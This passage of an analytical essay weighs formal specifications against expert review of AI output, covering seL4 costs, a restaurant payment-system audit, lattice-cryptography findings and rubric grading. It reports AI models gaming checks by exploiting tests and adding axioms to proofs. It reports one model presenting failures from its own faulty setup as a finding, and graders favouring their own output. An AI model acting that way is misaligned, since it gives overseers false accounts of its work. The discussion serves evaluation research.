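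The two faults take different amounts of expert time to find. A program can catch an added axiom by comparing the two files, much as Lean's comparator does. A mistranslated premise leaves the files consistent, and the model judge missed some of these, so a person may have to read the translation. Because of these misses, the one-pass runs may also have contained more exploitation than Kim and colleagues found. Both models date from 2025, and the problems used invented concepts instead of Mathlib's definitions, so the rates may not carry over to mathematics.

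### Closed and open domains

If a theorem is stated faithfully and the checker is sound, no unintended proof can pass. The share e is then zero, so 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ is zero for any n. The one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was as adequate for a system that wrote 13 million lines of proof as it would have been for a student. The statement doesn't have to become more complete as provers improve, provided that the prover can't change it or the definitions it uses. A stronger prover can still find bugs in the checker, but developers can fix each bug once for all theorems.

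In mathematics, stronger models can improve specifications as well as test them harder. A stronger prover is more likely to reveal an error in a formal statement, as Aristotle did by quickly proving the easier version of Erdős Problem 124. Models also find flaws before anyone relies on a statement, as they did in the AnnalsChallenge audits.

A program proof covers every input, so no amount of search will find an input that makes the program violate the stated property. But a stronger optimizer can still sacrifice speed, memory use or readability if the specification doesn't include them.

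Test suites and learned scores are even more open, and stronger optimizers mostly do need more complete versions of them. They need to become more complete as searches get longer and tasks get harder, even if each new model exploits the old tasks less. Developers can reuse some of this work across many tasks. For example, Thaman made general repairs to the testing environment, such as restricting which files a model could read, and cut the average exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in task success. A requirement missing from one task's tests takes more work to fix, because somebody who knows the task has to notice that an output is wrong even though it passed.

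## Expert judgments that resist specification, and the cost of upkeep

An expert who notices a missing requirement can often add it to the specification. But nobody knows how to specify much of what experts judge. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal methods company Galois, argues that the same is true of most software.

In the essay's thought experiment, aliens will spare humanity only in exchange for verified software. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive but possible, because people have already verified a compiler. Nobody could begin verifying a web browser, because nobody can define exactly what a correct browser does. Word processors and the PDF document format have the same problem. Nobody has written specifications for these, and Galois sees reason to believe that no precise and coherent ones are possible.

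According to the essay, the most useful specifications tend to share five features:

- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- They are easy to reason about.
- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it.
- Designers and users agree that the system should match them.
- They change little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels fit this description, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded.

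PDF has proved hard to specify formally, even though it has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Users blame the reading program when a file won't open, so each program repairs faulty files in its own way, and two programs can interpret the same file differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois found some files that were clearly good and some that were clearly bad, but it couldn't classify most of them. After several years of work, its formal specification still didn't match what existing programs do or settle what they should do.

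This is good evidence that some complete specifications are out of reach, but partial ones can still be useful. The Rust compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language has no memory errors, whatever the program is for. Galois accepts that most systems have a core that obeys some formal specification. It also notes that it took half a century of work to make today's specifiable systems specifiable, so more systems could become specifiable. Pure mathematics has a similar limit, since Browning and colleagues had formally stated only 50 of 207 main theorems from the Annals.

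Asking the client doesn't always help. In Galois's experience, clients often haven't thought about the situation, and each answer leads to another question they haven't thought about either.

### What seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel shows what a specification costs when one is possible. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the figures for 2009, when the research group finished the first proof:

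| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, of which 7,500 are verified |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, unverified |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Design, documentation, code and proof | about 25 person-years |
| Estimate for doing it all again | under 10 person-years |

The effort found 144 bugs in the C code, on top of 16 that testing and early use had found.

AI now mostly removes the work of writing the proof. Kleppmann puts the seL4 proof at 20 person-years, or half a person-day for every line of code. Subtracting that from the total leaves about 5 person-years for everything else, though the two sources may divide the work differently. If models did all the proving, human effort would fall to about a fifth. It would fall further if they also wrote the code, but somebody would still have to decide what the kernel should do and check that the specification requires it. That work grows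 with the kernel, because the parts of seL4 with more code also tend to have longer specifications.

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that 8 to 10 large reusable specifications for basic components, such as kernels, processors and databases, would take 100 to 120 person-years. That is 10 to 15 person-years each, more than Trustworthy Systems' estimate for redoing all of seL4. The whole software industry could share these specifications, so the cost per user would be tiny.

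### When requirements change

By 2015 the proof files for the seL4 kernel had grown from 200,000 lines to around 500,000, as its developers added features and proved more about the kernel. A proof spares developers from fixing coding errors in the verified part, but users still want new features and better performance. Each such change may require someone to edit the specification, validate the edit and obtain a new proof. Of these three tasks, proving is the only one that models can take over with little risk.

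If nobody updates a specification when requirements change, it stops describing what people want. When Galois tells a client that a system violates its specification, a typical reply is that the client changed the requirement six months ago. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* adds that specifications need updating when the implementation or verification tools change.

Upkeep adds a term to the first section's cost formula. Suppose each revision takes R hours of expert time, and the specification checks M outputs between revisions. As outputs accumulate, the initial cost of writing and validating the specification becomes negligible, and expert time per output approaches

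R/M + (1 − c)h

Here h is still the time to read one output and c the share of the judgment that the specification covers. With h = 2, c = 0.9 and a six-hour revision:

| Outputs between revisions (M) | Expert hours per output | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 10% more |
| 10 | 0.8 | 60% less |
| 100 | 0.26 | 87% less |

The effect of upkeep therefore depends on why the number of outputs is growing. If a company has models make more attempts at each change, M rises and upkeep per output falls. If AI lets the company change its products more often, revisions and outputs both increase, and expert time increases with them.

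### A restaurant's payment system

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes the upkeep of a small payment system that Claude models wrote and that is in daily use at Dubray's Thai restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. The software has to keep the register, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. The register has no direct connection to the terminal, so it checks the processor for updates every two seconds.

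Claude agents built a 530-line formal model of the payment code and its surroundings. The code's core module has 2,725 lines. A checker then explored every situation the model could reach. One requirement was that no charge gets lost. A charge is lost if the processor has taken the money but the register shows the sale as declined or canceled, with no record of the payment and no note to look for it later.

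The main payment paths met the requirements, but the audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In the worst, an employee cancels a sale just as the register is sending the payment request. The register shows the sale as canceled, but the customer can still tap a card and pay, and no later check would find the charge. In another, the software recorded payments of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid.

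Dubray also tested specifications against traces of the running code. Each test records the system's state before and after an action, and a specification passes if it correctly predicts the state after the action. The method comes from SysMoBench, a benchmark of 11 real systems. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that the specifications leading models wrote for these systems were nearly always valid in form but matched only about 46% of the real behavior, because the models described the textbook version of a system instead of the actual one. On the restaurant's software, Claude Fable 5 predicted all 101 results in every attempt.

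Those traces came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment processor, and it had the same mistake as the code. In both, when the register repeats a request, the processor's reply gives the original transaction number in a certain field. One experiment with the processor's own test service showed that the real reply puts the number elsewhere, so the code for recovering from repeated requests could never run. Comparing the code with the emulator could not have revealed the mistake, because both had it.

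Fixing the gaps took several rounds. Dubray rechecked the model after a first patch and found that the software could still record a partial payment before rejecting it. Work on a second patch then exposed a related mistake in the first. The old specification failed 6 of 99 new traces, exactly those where the first patch had changed the behavior. This is encouraging because a machine can identify the outdated parts of a specification. Two models also wrote ten new specifications from the patched code, and all of them matched every trace.

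Two decisions had to come from the owner because no formal tool could have derived them from the code. An early version of the patch issued refunds automatically. Dubray removed this feature because the register can't limit refunds to particular employees, so anyone on the staff could have issued them. Dubray also accepted that a crash could lose track of a charge, since the bills are small and staff are there to sort it out.

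Dubray audited his own system using models from the same family that wrote it, so the audit was not independent. Most of the findings count against his work, though, which makes them easier to believe.

### The ceiling on savings

The expert still spends (1 − c)h hours on each output instead of h, no matter how many outputs share a specification, so expert time can fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − c).

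| Share covered (c) | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |

In the first section's example, where c is 90%, expert time is already reduced 8.7-fold at 1,000 outputs. Faster checkers and better provers can't raise that reduction above tenfold. If the number of outputs then grows tenfold, total expert time returns to about its original level. Upkeep lowers the limit. With a six-hour revision every ten outputs, expert time falls from 2 hours per output to 0.8, only a 2.5-fold reduction.

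The share c has to be a share of the expert's time, not of the requirements. Suppose a specification covers nine out of ten requirements, and the tenth is that the code should be easy to maintain. The expert still has to read all the code to judge that, so the specification may save very little time.

### What a machine-checked attack means

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides information in problems about many-dimensional grids of points and is meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. One paper described new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that many organizations are adopting (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The other three supported the security of lattice systems.

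Those organizations needed to know whether to keep adopting the standards, and they couldn't tell from the theorems. Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. Two weeks later the panel published its judgment in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The new result describes how the number of operations needed for an attack grows with n, the size of the system's building blocks. Ignoring some smaller factors, the attack takes about n^(a·log₂ n) operations, where a is a constant that this kind of result doesn't determine. Both standards use n = 256, so the attack would take about 2^(64a) operations. If a were 1, that would be 2⁶⁴ operations, which a large supercomputer performs in under a minute, although quantum operations require far more resources. If a were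 20, the growth rate would be the same, but the attack would take 2¹²⁸⁰ operations, which no machine could ever perform.

The panel estimated, with help from AI models, that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. It also noted that the standards become stronger by using more blocks of size 256, not larger blocks, so a result about growing n has little direct bearing on them.

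Someone could perhaps also turn the estimate of the resources the attack needs into a theorem. The rest of the assessment would be much harder to specify. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. It also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and standardizing more alternatives even if they are less efficient. This advice depends on guesses about future research and on how much inefficiency is worth accepting for safety.

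### Research tasks graded by hand

Research also involves a lot of judgment that is hard to specify. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

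In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round that included a pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A checker could have confirmed the 22% figure, but it took someone who understood the experiment to see that a faulty setup had caused the failures. Now that the mistake is known, a simple automatic check could catch it next time.

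Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The time experts spend on review can therefore fall without any new specification if a model becomes reliable enough that people stop checking most of its work.

### Rubrics

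Epoch graded these tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good output should meet. A rubric falls between expert review and a formal specification, because experts write the criteria in ordinary language and a model can apply them to any number of outputs. Rubrics can cover judgments that nobody could express in code, but the model has to interpret each criterion and sometimes misreads it.

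HealthBench, an early large example that OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on thousands of medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader decides whether the response meets it. To test model graders, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 responses, using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with the physicians, where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. Even an ideal grader would probably score below 1, because most responses had grades from more than one physician and no grader could match them all where they disagreed.

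*Does the Citation Matter?* used the HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-generated health summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 85% were each written for a single conversation. A rubric written by physicians can therefore be reused for every new model, but most of its criteria won't apply to a new question.

Scores also depend on the grader. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared GPT-5.1 as a grader with its own physician-aligned judge. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models in the comparison, so a fixed pass mark wouldn't represent the same standard under both graders.

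Agreement was higher in *PaperBench*, which tests whether models can replicate machine-learning research. Its best judge, built on o3-mini, scored 0.83 against human experts on a similar scale. The graders in these tests are old, and newer models would probably agree with experts more often. But Hong also found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a grader.

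### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues made the most ambitious proposal for replacing review with specifications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

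For a delivery drone, the specification might be that the drone never hits a person. The world model would describe the wind, the drone's sensors and how people move, and the proof would cover every situation the model allows. If the model allows winds of up to 15 meters per second, the proof would not cover stronger gusts.

*Beliefs about Formal Methods and AI Safety* distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification from the gap between the specification and the world. A proof closes only the first. Dubray's emulator was a very small world model, covering a single documented payment service, and it still had an error that only contact with the real service revealed.

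Harm is also hard to define. A specification that forbids any chance of injury would ground every drone, while one that forbids only collisions would allow a drone whose battery sets fire to a roof.

The main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that comparable safety proofs don't exist even for simpler machines. There is no proof that DNA synthesis machines can't be used to make smallpox, or that drones can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were remotely practical, we should know of several. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers promise far more than it can deliver.

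A proponent replied in the comments that verifying every conceivable program is impossible but unnecessary, because designers can build systems to be verifiable. The proponent also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and believed this would lead to many more safety applications.

The forecast about theorem proving was right. That also weakens the critics' argument, because there may have been so few examples in 2024 because proofs took so much work. But easier proofs don't supply a world model or a definition of harm, and there seems to have been no comparable advance in either. Even the foundations for software are incomplete. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, which is much more hopeful than the company's other essay, describes proof as abundant but criticizes the dozens of incompatible formal accounts of the programming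 language C and related parts of computing. These incompatibilities exist even though C, unlike weather or crowds, was designed by people and has a written standard.

The approach looks most practical for narrow requirements, such as keeping a drone inside a marked area. Such a specification is short, and engineers can test the world model with real flights. They would have to repeat some of those tests whenever the drone's motors, software or surroundings changed.
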